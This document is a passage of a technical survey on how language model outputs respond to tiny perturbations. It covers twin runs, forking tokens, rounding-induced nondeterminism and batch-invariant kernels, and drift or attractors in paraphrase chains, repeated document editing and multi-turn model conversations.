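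| Very small | They part almost at once | The perturbed tokens make up most of what the model reads |
| Intermediate | They never part | The shared context weakens the noise at first, and then identical new tokens push the prompt out of the window |
| Large | They part after a delay | The perturbed prompt stays within reach |

With intermediate windows, the perturbation can still affect the text after the prompt has left the window if the program keeps the hidden states of earlier tokens. A generated token that attended to the prompt carries some of the perturbation in its own state, which later tokens can attend to. Each layer can pass the perturbation on by w − 1 positions, so 28 layers can carry it up to 28(w − 1) positions, or 1,372 tokens for a window of 50. If the twins still agree after that, they have become identical and can no longer diverge.

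The experiment shows that the perturbation reaches later tokens through attention, which the architecture already implies. It is weaker evidence for chaos, because a chaotic system keeps amplifying a difference after the original disturbance has ended. Here the difference died out once the model could no longer attend to the altered prompt, unless the difference had already changed a token. Jaca and colleagues mention similar behavior in a second model but give no figures. The noise was also only a fifth of their stated floor.

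### Recurrence plots and dimension

Jaca and colleagues also used recurrence plots to look for signs of chaos within single runs. A recurrence plot has a dot at (i, j) if the states at steps i and j are closer than a threshold, which they set so that 3% or 5% of all pairs counted as close. If a run retraces an earlier stretch of its path, the dots form a diagonal line. A periodic run produces long, unbroken diagonals, random noise produces isolated dots, and the Lorenz system produces broken diagonals of varying length.

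The plots for the first layer resembled noise. The plots for deeper layers had many short diagonals. They also had blocks where the text stayed on one topic and stripes where it followed a fixed format, such as a list. Jaca and colleagues interpreted the short diagonals as a sign that similar stretches of the run separate again, as in a chaotic system.

Ordinary prose could produce the same pattern. If a text uses a six-word phrase twice, the hidden states may be similar for those six words and then separate because the sentences continue differently. Having the model read a human-written text would be a useful control. The tokens would be fixed in advance, so short diagonals in the plot could not come from the model's output being fed back as input.

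The correlation dimension D₂ measures how the share of pairs closer than ε, C(ε), grows with ε:

C(ε) ~ ε^D₂.

When the distance ε doubles, the share of point pairs closer than ε doubles for points spread along a line (D₂ = 1) and quadruples for points spread over a plane (D₂ = 2). In the experiment, first-layer states behaved much like random vectors, while last-layer states had a dimension far below 1,536, the number of values that describe each state. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted this pattern in the last layer. The measured dimension depended on the choice of distance, and Jaca and colleagues treat it as a sign of structure rather than a precise estimate.

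But structure can exist without chaos. A simple cycle also has a low dimension. In the same analysis, the vocabulary's embeddings, a set of about 150,000 points with no dynamics, also had a much lower dimension than random vectors.

### Thresholds without chaos

A system can be very sensitive to small differences without repeatedly amplifying them. Two raindrops that land on opposite sides of a ridge may end up in different seas, even if the water in each valley flows smoothly. The first different token may work the same way. The perturbation determines which of two continuations the model writes, and the distance jumps because those continuations differ.

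The number of tokens before two texts first differ could help to distinguish this threshold effect from exponential growth. Suppose noise of size δ typically shifts a gap by cδ. If c stays about the same along the text and small gaps of every size are about equally common, the chance that a gap is small enough to reverse is proportional to δ. The average wait until the first different token is then proportional to 1/δ, so noise a tenth as large would lengthen an average wait of 500 tokens to about 5,000. With exponential growth at a rate λ per token, the same reduction would add only ln(10)/λ tokens, or about 230 if λ is 0.01.

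In the unrestricted runs of Jaca and colleagues, the noise varied only by a factor of two, too little for a convincing test. The perturbation can't compound while the texts agree, which favors the threshold explanation for the wait. Once the texts differ, each new token can influence the next, so repeated stretching is possible, but the distance saturates so quickly that there is hardly any time to measure the stretching.

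These results on generated text come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model. They are good evidence that tiny perturbations can redirect its answers, but they don't establish chaos.

### Tokens that decide an answer

Replacing one token may change only the phrasing or also the conclusion. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call a token that strongly affects the outcome a forking token. They looked for such tokens in GPT-3.5's answers to 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

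For each question, the researchers first generated a base answer. At every position in it, they swapped in each alternative token that the model had given a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations, and had another model extract the final answers. This gave a distribution of final answers for each position. They then used a statistical test to look for change points, where the distribution shifts abruptly.

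They also estimated survival, the probability that a sampled answer avoids every alternative token that would greatly change this distribution. If h is the total probability of such alternatives at one position, survival is the product of 1 − h over all positions. (The printed formula multiplies the h values themselves, which can't produce the reported numbers.)

| Task | Answers with a change point | Average survival |
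|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip, tracking a coin | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter, joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA, multiple-choice mathematics | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU, questions from many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze, short stories | 7% | 0.27 |

In one HotpotQA example, the model had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until token 34, where the base answer continued with "Mia". From then on, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. A less obvious forking token appeared in an arithmetic problem, where the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or "by".

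These figures describe random sampling, which can pick an unlikely token without any perturbation. Under greedy decoding, a small perturbation can change the chosen token only when the top tokens are nearly tied. In one physics question, the answer depended on whether a number began with 9 (54% probability) or 8 (29%). Those probabilities correspond to a logit gap of 0.62, which is wider than any gap at which the twins in Khan and Kumar R first diverged.

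Thirty continuations also leave a lot of noise in each distribution. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with two eight-billion-parameter models on 100 MMLU questions, using 200 continuations per alternative, and 1,000 for two questions. The variation between independent sets of samples fell almost exactly with the square root of the sample size, as expected from sampling alone. With hundreds of continuations, the distributions changed smoothly except at a few forking points, so much of the apparent instability at other tokens was sampling noise. The follow-up covers only multiple-choice questions and fairly short answers, and forks may be more common in longer or more open tasks.

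Checking the model's uncertainty takes less computation than other ways of looking for forks, but it is less reliable. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that high uncertainty often reflects a choice between equivalent wordings, such as "company" and "company's", so its method also samples continuations to see whether the choice matters. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) used the model's confidence to help choose branching points. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, 83% of these points fell within or right after a key reasoning step, and the most common tokens were variables, digits and operators. This suggests that short mathematical symbols are good places to look for forks, but it doesn't show that changing each one would change the answer.

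### Different wording and different answers

The share of twins that reach the same result despite different texts varies widely. Du and colleagues compared the two number formats on both measures.

| Model and task | Identical text | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, GSM8K | 41% | 58% gave the same final number |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HumanEval | 26.2% | 97.6% both passed or both failed the tests |

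HumanEval contains programming problems, and its tests ignore many differences between programs. Two programs that fail for different reasons also count as having the same result. On GSM8K, two responses agree only if their final numbers match. Assuming that identical texts always gave the same number, 17 of the 59 TinyLlama pairs with different texts agreed on the answer and 42 didn't.

The model's ability may matter as much as the task. Switching formats changed whether Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly on 19% of the GSM8K problems, although its overall accuracy only moved from 27% to 28%. Llama-3.2-3B solved 66% of the problems with its own chat format, and switching changed whether it answered correctly on only 2%. A model that can solve a problem may reach the same answer in several ways, whereas a guess can easily change with the wording. Two models with different prompt formats are too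 few to confirm this.

Khan and Kumar R found even fewer changes on the multiple-choice questions in ARC. Of 192 pairs of differing answers in which both named an option, only two pairs named different letters. In some pairs, the answers may have named the letter before the texts diverged, so their agreement would show only that the divergence came late.

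## Rounding errors as small perturbations

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. The difference starts with rounding, because a computer stores only a limited number of digits of each number. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, has 11 binary digits, and the 32-bit format FP32 has 24.

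### Why the order of addition matters

With so few digits, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The first BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078, so anything between 1 and about 1.0039 rounds down to 1:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 → 1.0078,
(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1 + 0.0027 → 1.

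FP32 gives the same result in both orders here. But for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the two sums differ in the last binary digit even in FP32.

A layer adds up thousands of products for every number it computes, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides these additions among many small processors. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers and two processors. If the GPU handles a single text, one processor computes a + b while the other computes c + d, and a final step adds the two results. If it handles four texts at once, there are enough sums to keep both processors busy, so each processor computes whole sums as ((a + b) + c) + d. The fastest way to divide the additions therefore depends on the batch size, the number of texts in progress together.

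*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, attributes the varying answers to changes in batch size. A server groups the requests that arrive together, so traffic from other users affects the order in which numbers are added, and with it the last digits of each result. The paper argues against the common explanation that processors finish in an unpredictable order. Generating text normally involves no additions whose order depends on which processor finishes first, and 1,000 repetitions of the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gave the same bits every time.

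The order also depends on the hardware. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that different GPUs use different kernels (the small programs that carry out single operations) and that NVIDIA's matrix units round differently from one generation to the next. Spreading a model over more GPUs changes the order too.

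### Eighty answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, and the most common version appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Those 8 answers account for at most 8 versions, so at least 72 versions diverged from one another later.

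In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers that Llama-3.1-8B generated one at a time with its answers to the same requests on a busy server. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but in most cases hardly any tokens matched between the first difference and the second. Part of this contrast may come from comparing the texts position by position without realigning them.

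Yuan and colleagues measured how rounding errors affect benchmark results. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviations of accuracy (in percentage points) and output length (in tokens) across the set-ups for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Length: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
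|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

(Two of the zeros for accuracy in FP32, and the one in FP16, appear in the original as numbers around 10⁻¹⁷, presumably rounding errors in the calculation of the standard deviation.)

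Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is a little under three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16. The 9,000-token spread in length, which the abstract calls a difference, is a standard deviation, so two particular set-ups can be further apart. The first two models are reasoning models, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that such models are less stable. Their longer answers give rounding more chances to change a token. However, reasoning models were allowed 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, which limits how much the lengths of the other models' answers could vary.

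Such differences can also look like effects of training. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes two evaluations of a model with no training in between. On one geometry problem, its two answers were identical for 1,523 characters and then diverged mid-sentence. The scoring counted the problem as one the model had lost the ability to solve.

### How the number of changed tokens depends on precision

Rounding changes a token when it changes which logit is largest. BF16's coarse spacing makes ties more likely. Between 16 and 32, BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so two logits in this range are either equal or differ by at least 0.125.

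Cooper and colleagues measured the gaps and the shifts. They ran three models with three to eight billion parameters on three types of GPU and compared the logits up to the first differing token. In BF16, changing the GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063. They also tested LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues that stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. With LayerCast, the median shift between two of the GPU types was 0.000018.

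About 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1. For smaller values, the share of positions with a gap below x was roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. Only about half the shifts go in the direction that narrows the gap, so the chance that a shift of size s changes the token is

p ≈ ½ · ρ · s.

With ρ = 0.1, the median shift in BF16 gives each token about a 0.3% chance of changing, or an average of one change every 320 tokens or so. The median shift with LayerCast gives about one change every 1.1 million tokens. Each additional decimal digit of precision makes changes ten times rarer, but no finite precision rules them out.

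This helps decide between the two explanations of first-divergence time in the previous section. Switching from BF16 to LayerCast would make the average wait before divergence 3,500 times longer if there is a threshold, but only about 800 tokens longer if differences grow exponentially at 0.01 per token. Cooper and colleagues used their measured gaps and shifts to predict the share of problems with different texts as 1 − (1 − p)^L for answers of L tokens, which assumes no growth from token to token. Across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method, the median ratio of predicted to measured share was 1.5, while the measured shares ranged from 0.08% to 100%. Several measured shares were close to 100%, where any large p fits, but the low shares with LayerCast are good evidence for the threshold explanation.

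### Three regimes inside one pass

*Numerical Instability and Chaos*, by Islam and four co-authors at Florida State University, studies how tiny perturbations develop through a single pass. They added a vector of length ε to the input embedding and compared the final hidden states, mostly in FP32. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts from each of two datasets, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on only 10 from each. They distinguish three regimes.

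| Regime | Size of the perturbation in Llama-3.1-8B | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Below roughly 10⁻¹⁰ | Every bit of the final hidden state stays the same |
| Dominated by rounding | Measured at 10⁻¹⁰ | The difference grows by about the same factor in every direction |
| Dominated by the input change | Measured at 0.1 | The difference grows most in the directions that the Jacobian stretches most |

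They give no exact boundary between the second and third regimes. The first boundary depends on the input and the direction of the perturbation. It averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹ across 4,096 directions, with occasional values near 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, even though the Jacobian stretches some of these directions by a factor of 615 and others hardly at all. The regimes begin at larger perturbations in BF16 and at smaller ones in 64-bit arithmetic.

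The spacing of FP32 numbers explains the stable regime. Near 0.01, neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 10⁻⁹ apart. A perturbation of length 10⁻¹⁰, spread evenly over the 4,096 numbers of an embedding, changes each by about 1.6 × 10⁻¹², so nearly all of them round back to their old values. If every difference disappears, the two runs are identical from then on. But if a few numbers near zero change, later sums can round differently, and the difference spreads. Islam and colleagues call this an avalanche and locate it in the early layers, where a perturbation either vanishes or starts to grow.

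The final hidden state therefore responds in steps. As ε increased in tiny increments, most left it unchanged and a few made it jump. The median ratio of output change to input change was zero, while the mean for Llama was in the millions. The large ratios come mostly from dividing a jump by a very small increment, although Islam and colleagues interpret them as chaotic amplification. For example, if rounding moves the output by 0.0001 and the increment is 10⁻¹⁰, the ratio is a million. Rounding caused the same problem in Jones's twin method, where it set a lower limit on the measured exponent.

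Another experiment in the paper supports this interpretation. A single estimate of the stretch in the most sensitive direction was above 900, but averaging over 100 slightly different inputs brought it down to about 600, close to the Jacobian's value of 615. The network stretches differences, including those that rounding introduces in early layers, by a factor of hundreds rather than millions.

The jumps also had little effect on the choice of token. For Llama on one dataset and GPT-OSS on both, the average and smallest logit gaps were equal to four decimal places. Islam and colleagues looked for changes of token by moving an input to a near tie and then testing a fine grid of perturbations around it. About 16% of neighbouring grid points had different leading tokens. Rounding can therefore decide a near tie, but the experiment didn't measure how often near ties occur in ordinary use. They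 also suggest that rounding explains failures in systems of several models, but they didn't test any such system.

### Rounding as a probe of sensitivity

Rounding errors let researchers study perturbations far smaller than any edit of a text. In Liu and Chu's experiment, changing the wording around a question moved the log probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.49 in one model. Changing the GPU typically shifts the logit gap by about 40 times less than that in BF16, and by more than 100,000 times less with LayerCast. These figures come from different models and measure slightly different quantities, so the comparison is rough. Rounding also leaves the prompt's meaning unchanged, so it gives no reason for a correct answer to change.

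Rounding error is a poor substitute for a controlled perturbation because it adds new differences in every layer and at every token, while twin runs should differ only at the start. An experimenter can set its approximate size by choosing a number format, but can't choose its direction. The effect of these differences depends on the loop. In Jones's soft-token experiments, for example, changing only the batch layout altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in 7 of 192 periodic ones.

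### Ways to make runs repeatable

Calculating in FP32 makes differences rare, but according to Yuan and colleagues it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32. In their tests, fewer than 3.4% of problems still produced different texts across set-ups.

Using higher precision in only part of the network can help or backfire. Du and colleagues recalculated the final logits in FP32 whenever the gap fell below 0.001. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of texts that were identical in BF16 and FP16 by 22 to 36 percentage points and took less than 4% more time. When they extended FP32 to earlier parts of the network, agreement fell from 63% to 44%. Recalculating the logits stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more.

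Thinking Machines Lab instead used kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The fixed order is slower because it doesn't adapt to the amount of work. In a test with an eight-billion-parameter model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

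LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted this approach. In later measurements, Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's repeatable mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second, and Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74% for kernels that use this approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a model whose developers wrote their own kernels, describes the overhead as negligible. The slowdown seems to depend heavily on how much work developers put into the kernels.

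Two newer systems keep most of the standard kernels and control the batch shape. LLM-42 generates tokens in the usual way, then recalculates them in groups of fixed size. If a token differs, LLM-42 discards it and everything after it. In the worst of eight workloads, it recomputed 11% of the tokens. CoRun processes each prompt alone and fills the batch with dummy entries during generation, so the shape never changes. Zhao and colleagues measured 15% to 324% higher throughput than with batch-invariant kernels. Their system also ties random numbers to requests, so the same seed gives the same text even when the model samples at random.

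CoRun's guarantee doesn't cover changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or the number of GPUs that share the model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) also notes that batch-invariant kernels can't compensate for a change in the number of GPUs. Cooper and colleagues addressed the hardware problem by fixing the order of every addition in the model's large matrix multiplications. Their method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. Across three types of GPU, the texts still differed on only one problem, in one of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark they tested. They traced the difference to an attention kernel that the method doesn't control.

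### Repeatable runs can still be sensitive

Fixing the order of addition removes one source of small differences but doesn't change how sensitive the model is to others. The logistic map with r = 4 is exactly repeatable on one computer and still chaotic. Similarly, a model running on batch-invariant kernels always gives the same birthplace for Feynman when the prompt is the same, but the two candidate birthplaces may still be nearly tied, and an extra space in the prompt could reverse their order.

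Cooper and colleagues found by accident that changing the date in a prompt can change the output. The standard prompt format for Llama-3.2 includes the current date, so when a set of runs continued past midnight, some copies of a prompt contained a different date. Up to 37.6% of the texts diverged in comparisons that would otherwise have shown no divergence. This also affected the repeatable system, because the input itself had changed. The researchers had to keep the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

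Repeatable runs are nevertheless useful for studying sensitivity, because they remove the accidental differences that greedy decoding alone leaves between twin runs.

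## Feeding whole texts back: paraphrase chains and conversations

A tool that repeatedly paraphrases its own output reads only the latest version in each round. Suppose one chain starts with "The shop shuts at six" and another with "The store closes at six". If the model rewrites both as "The shop closes at 6 p.m.", the chains will stay identical under greedy decoding, because both now give the model the same text.

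When rewrites are sampled at random, a chain forgets its starting text as the probabilities of its later texts stop depending on it. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves that, in a simplified rewriting process that moves at random among texts with the same content, the influence of the starting distribution shrinks roughly like (1 − γ)^k after k attempted rewrites. The spectral gap γ is large if the process moves easily among all the paraphrases and small if it has to pass through bottlenecks. With γ = 0.1, the influence falls to 1% after 44 attempts, but with γ = 0.001 it takes about 4,600.

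The theorem assumes that the content stays fixed, so it covers the loss of the original wording but not the loss of facts. It also applies to distributions of texts rather than individual texts. Two chains that have both lost their original wording can still end in different texts, just as two well-shuffled packs of cards end up in different orders.

A chain can also converge to a text that still depends on where it started. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 refined 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference for ten rounds. All 50 approximately converged, and the edits shrank roughly exponentially, although the model could still change a hyphen or a minor phrase. Because the abstracts described different papers, each presumably converged to a different text.

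### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds. The models came from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o families. The starting texts were 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences. In each round the model generated ten candidates at a temperature of 0.6, and the program passed the most probable one to the next round.

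The chains soon began to alternate between two groups of similar wordings. In one GPT-4o-mini chain, the filibuster was "a safeguard" in round 7, "a protection" in round 8 and "a safeguard" again in round 9. The cycle was approximate, since the round 9 version also contained the new word "simple".

To measure the alternation, Wang and colleagues compared each text T_i with the one two rounds earlier:

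τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) · Σ d(T_i, T_{i−2}), summed from i = 3 to M.

Here M is the number of rounds and d is the edit distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In English, τ was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence for alternation is that, across all pairs of rounds, even-numbered versions resembled each other more than they resembled odd-numbered ones. A high τ alone doesn't establish a cycle, because a chain that keeps repeating one text also has a τ of 1.

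Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to self-reinforcement, in which a model favours certain wordings and these become even easier to produce in the next round. In their chains, perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability, fell over successive rounds. This held both for producing each version from the one before and for reconstructing the earlier version from the later one. The ten candidates also became more alike.

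They add that the task is reversible, since a sentence is usually a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. The model must change the wording each time, and the most probable alternative may be the wording from the step before. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When the prompt also contained the previous version and the model had to repeat neither version, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

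Other reversible tasks gave similar scores, from 0.65 for turning informal text into formal text to 0.87 for translating back and forth. Translation alternates between two languages by design, so its score only means that the text returns nearly unchanged. The paraphrase cycles also persisted when the program switched at random among four prompts or alternated among four models.

The most effective remedy was to change which of the ten candidates the program passed to the next round. Picking one at random weakened the cycles, and picking the least probable weakened them further but lost more of the meaning. Wang and colleagues recommend the random choice. The result implies that their original selection rule had strengthened the cycles. An ordinary paraphrasing tool generates one version per round, which is closer to picking at random than to picking the best of ten.

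### How the instruction affects what survives

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, borrowed the transmission chain from research on human culture, where each participant retells what the previous one wrote. They gave six models 20 human-written texts and ran five chains of 50 rounds from each. The instruction was to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it or to continue it. They scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, then fitted a straight line to each score:

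x₅₀ = I + s · x₀.

The slope s is the average share of a starting difference that remains after 50 rounds. With s = 0.2, two texts whose lengths differ by 100 characters end up about 20 characters apart on average. Perez and colleagues call 1 − s the strength of the attractor. They call I/(1 − s), the value that the line maps to itself, the attractor's position.

Every combination of model, instruction and score had such an attractor. The attractors were strongest when the model was told to continue the text, weaker when it was told to take inspiration from it, and weakest when it was told to rephrase it. More open instructions therefore erased more of the starting text, probably because they require each new text to preserve less of the previous one. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties.

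The results of a single round could be misleading. When the instruction was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B's first texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but by the ninth round they were more toxic.

These slopes come closer to measuring sensitivity than the length of a single chain's path does, because they compare chains that start from different texts. But two stories can both reach a toxicity of zero and have nothing else in common. The 20 starting texts also differed in many ways, so the slopes don't show what happens after a one-word edit.

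Tacheny varied the instruction more drastically. Starting from the same sentence about music, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model at a temperature of 0.8 ran for 50 rounds under each of two prompts. With a prompt to make the text slightly more fluent, similarity between consecutive texts stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original settled near 0.75. With a prompt to summarize the text and then negate its main idea, consecutive similarity mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and similarity to the original mostly stayed below 0.2.

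Tacheny concludes that the instruction, not the model, determines whether a loop contracts or explores. The contrast between the prompts is clear, but the experiment used only one model, so it can't rule out an effect of the model. The negation prompt also requires a large change in every round, which almost guarantees low similarity. Tacheny scales every embedding to length one, so the measurements can't show this loop exploring without bound.

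Unlike the paraphrase chains of Wang and colleagues, the chains produced with the fluency prompt did not alternate. The choice of distance measure may explain the difference, since swapping "safeguard" for "protection" changes the edit distance but hardly changes a sentence embedding. Chance also affects whether a chain starts to cycle. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), some rephrasing chains at a temperature of 0.7 kept drifting, while others entered short cycles.

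### Content lost in repeated editing

When a work document is edited repeatedly, losing its original content is an error. If two ledgers differ in one payment, a perfect editor would preserve that difference through any number of edits, without shrinking or amplifying it.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated English texts into another language and back 100 times, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. When the other language was Thai, the tenth version described a bus being fined $50,000. In the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision and an explosion.

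They used another model to judge what share of each version's claims the original supported. French, German and Dutch preserved more than Vietnamese, Chinese and Thai. When each round passed through four other languages, with a random choice between the two models at every step, the score was 0.054 after 10 rounds and 0.04 after 100, so nearly all the loss came early. (The paper also reports average gradients as steep as −0.04. These can't be losses per round over 100 rounds, because they would add up to 4 on a scale that ends at 1.)

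Temperature made a large difference. In a test with 30 documents and French, factuality fell slightly in the first two rounds at a temperature near zero, then stayed level. At a temperature of 1, it continued to fall. Random sampling therefore caused much of the later loss in that test.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses more varied editing tasks. Its benchmark contains real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each task has an inverse. For example, a model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A program specific to each field compares the result with the original, and a perfect model would score 100 after every round trip.

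| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten. The top three models in the table, all current in spring 2026, lost about 25% on average. Only 16 months separate GPT 4o from GPT 5.4, so these scores may soon be out of date.

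Individual runs lost most of their content in a few large steps, although the averages look like steady decay. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points caused about 80% of the total loss. Even with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of runs had such a drop within 20 edits.

The loss slows down over time, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. If GPT 5.4 had lost the same share of its remaining score in every round trip as in the first, it would have finished at 56 instead of 71.5. In runs of 100 edits, its score fell below 60 with no sign of levelling off. These figures measure drift from the original, so they don't show whether a slightly different document would have failed at the same point.

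### Conversations and their end regions

The opening message usually stays in the context of a conversation, but how the conversation develops can still depend more on the models than on that message. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between copies of one model and others between different models. They converted each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so the remaining differences reflect how the models talk more than the topic.

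In debates between copies of the same model, the paths began in a shared region and then separated by model. Ko and Geiping measured this separation by dividing d²(A,B), the mean squared distance between the final replies of model A and those of its nearest neighbour B, by W_A, the mean squared distance of A's final replies from their own average. They interpret any score above 1 as separation, and the scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

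This threshold is too low. If D is the distance between the two models' averages, then

d²(A,B) = D² + W_A + W_B,

so the score can never be below 1. Two models with identical distributions of final replies would score 2, and four of the eight reported scores are lower than that. A low score doesn't prove that two regions overlap either, because their spread may lie in directions that don't separate the models.

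The repeated runs are better evidence. Models still moved to different regions when both participants had a neutral role instead of arguing for or against. In selected settings, debates repeated with three random seeds also ended in similar regions. This suggests the regions don't depend on a single random seed, but the check didn't cover every model and topic.

When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The replies of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68% closer, while those of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were very slightly further apart. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved along the line from its own usual end point, at 0, to its partner's, at 1. Claude Haiku moved least, averaging 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, averaging 0.67.

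Chance alone can produce values of this size. Three unrelated random points in a space with many dimensions give an average pull of 0.5, because the new end point is, on average, as close to the partner's end point as to the model's own. It is more informative that Claude Haiku pulled every partner more than the partner pulled it, since unrelated points would give equal pulls unless one model's replies vary less from run to run. Claude Haiku also often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more than they had with copies of themselves.

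A more extreme case comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document published with the model. As Ko and Geiping summarize it, more than 90% of conversations between copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a tiny vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied in a slightly more positive tone than the other had used. If so, the amplification would push nearly every conversation in the same direction, and the conversations would become more alike as they moved far from their starting points.

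### How a small edit can change the destination

A loop can shrink most differences and still be very sensitive in a few places. The map x → 1.5x − 0.5x³ has attracting fixed points at −1 and 1. Orbits that start at 0.5 and 0.6 are only 0.0009 apart after four steps, because both approach 1. But orbits that start at −0.001 and 0.001 end at opposite fixed points, because zero is the boundary between the two basins of attraction. Differences near zero grow by half at each step until the orbits reach regions where the map contracts. Both orbits have a negative Lyapunov exponent in the long run, even though a tiny change in the starting point changes where they end.

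Text loops also end in more than one place. In the chains of Perez and colleagues, positivity developed two peaks under both Llama 3 models, which a single fitted line can't represent. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites an experiment by Hintze and colleagues in which 700 loops alternated between describing an image and generating one from the description. The loops ended in just 12 dominant visual motifs, so many different starts led to the same motif, though no single motif drew them all.

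If a deterministic text loop has two or more destinations, at least one single-token edit to a starting text must change the destination. Single-token edits can turn any starting text into any other, so when two starts have different destinations, one of the edits between them must change where the loop ends. We can't infer from this how common such edits are or whether they look natural. With random sampling, chance can also carry a chain from one region to another.

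Most of the studies above follow single chains or compare very different starts, so they measure drift and end points. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing small edits when they altered 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The cycles survived small lexical changes fairly well, but the experiment added new differences in every round rather than a single one at the start.

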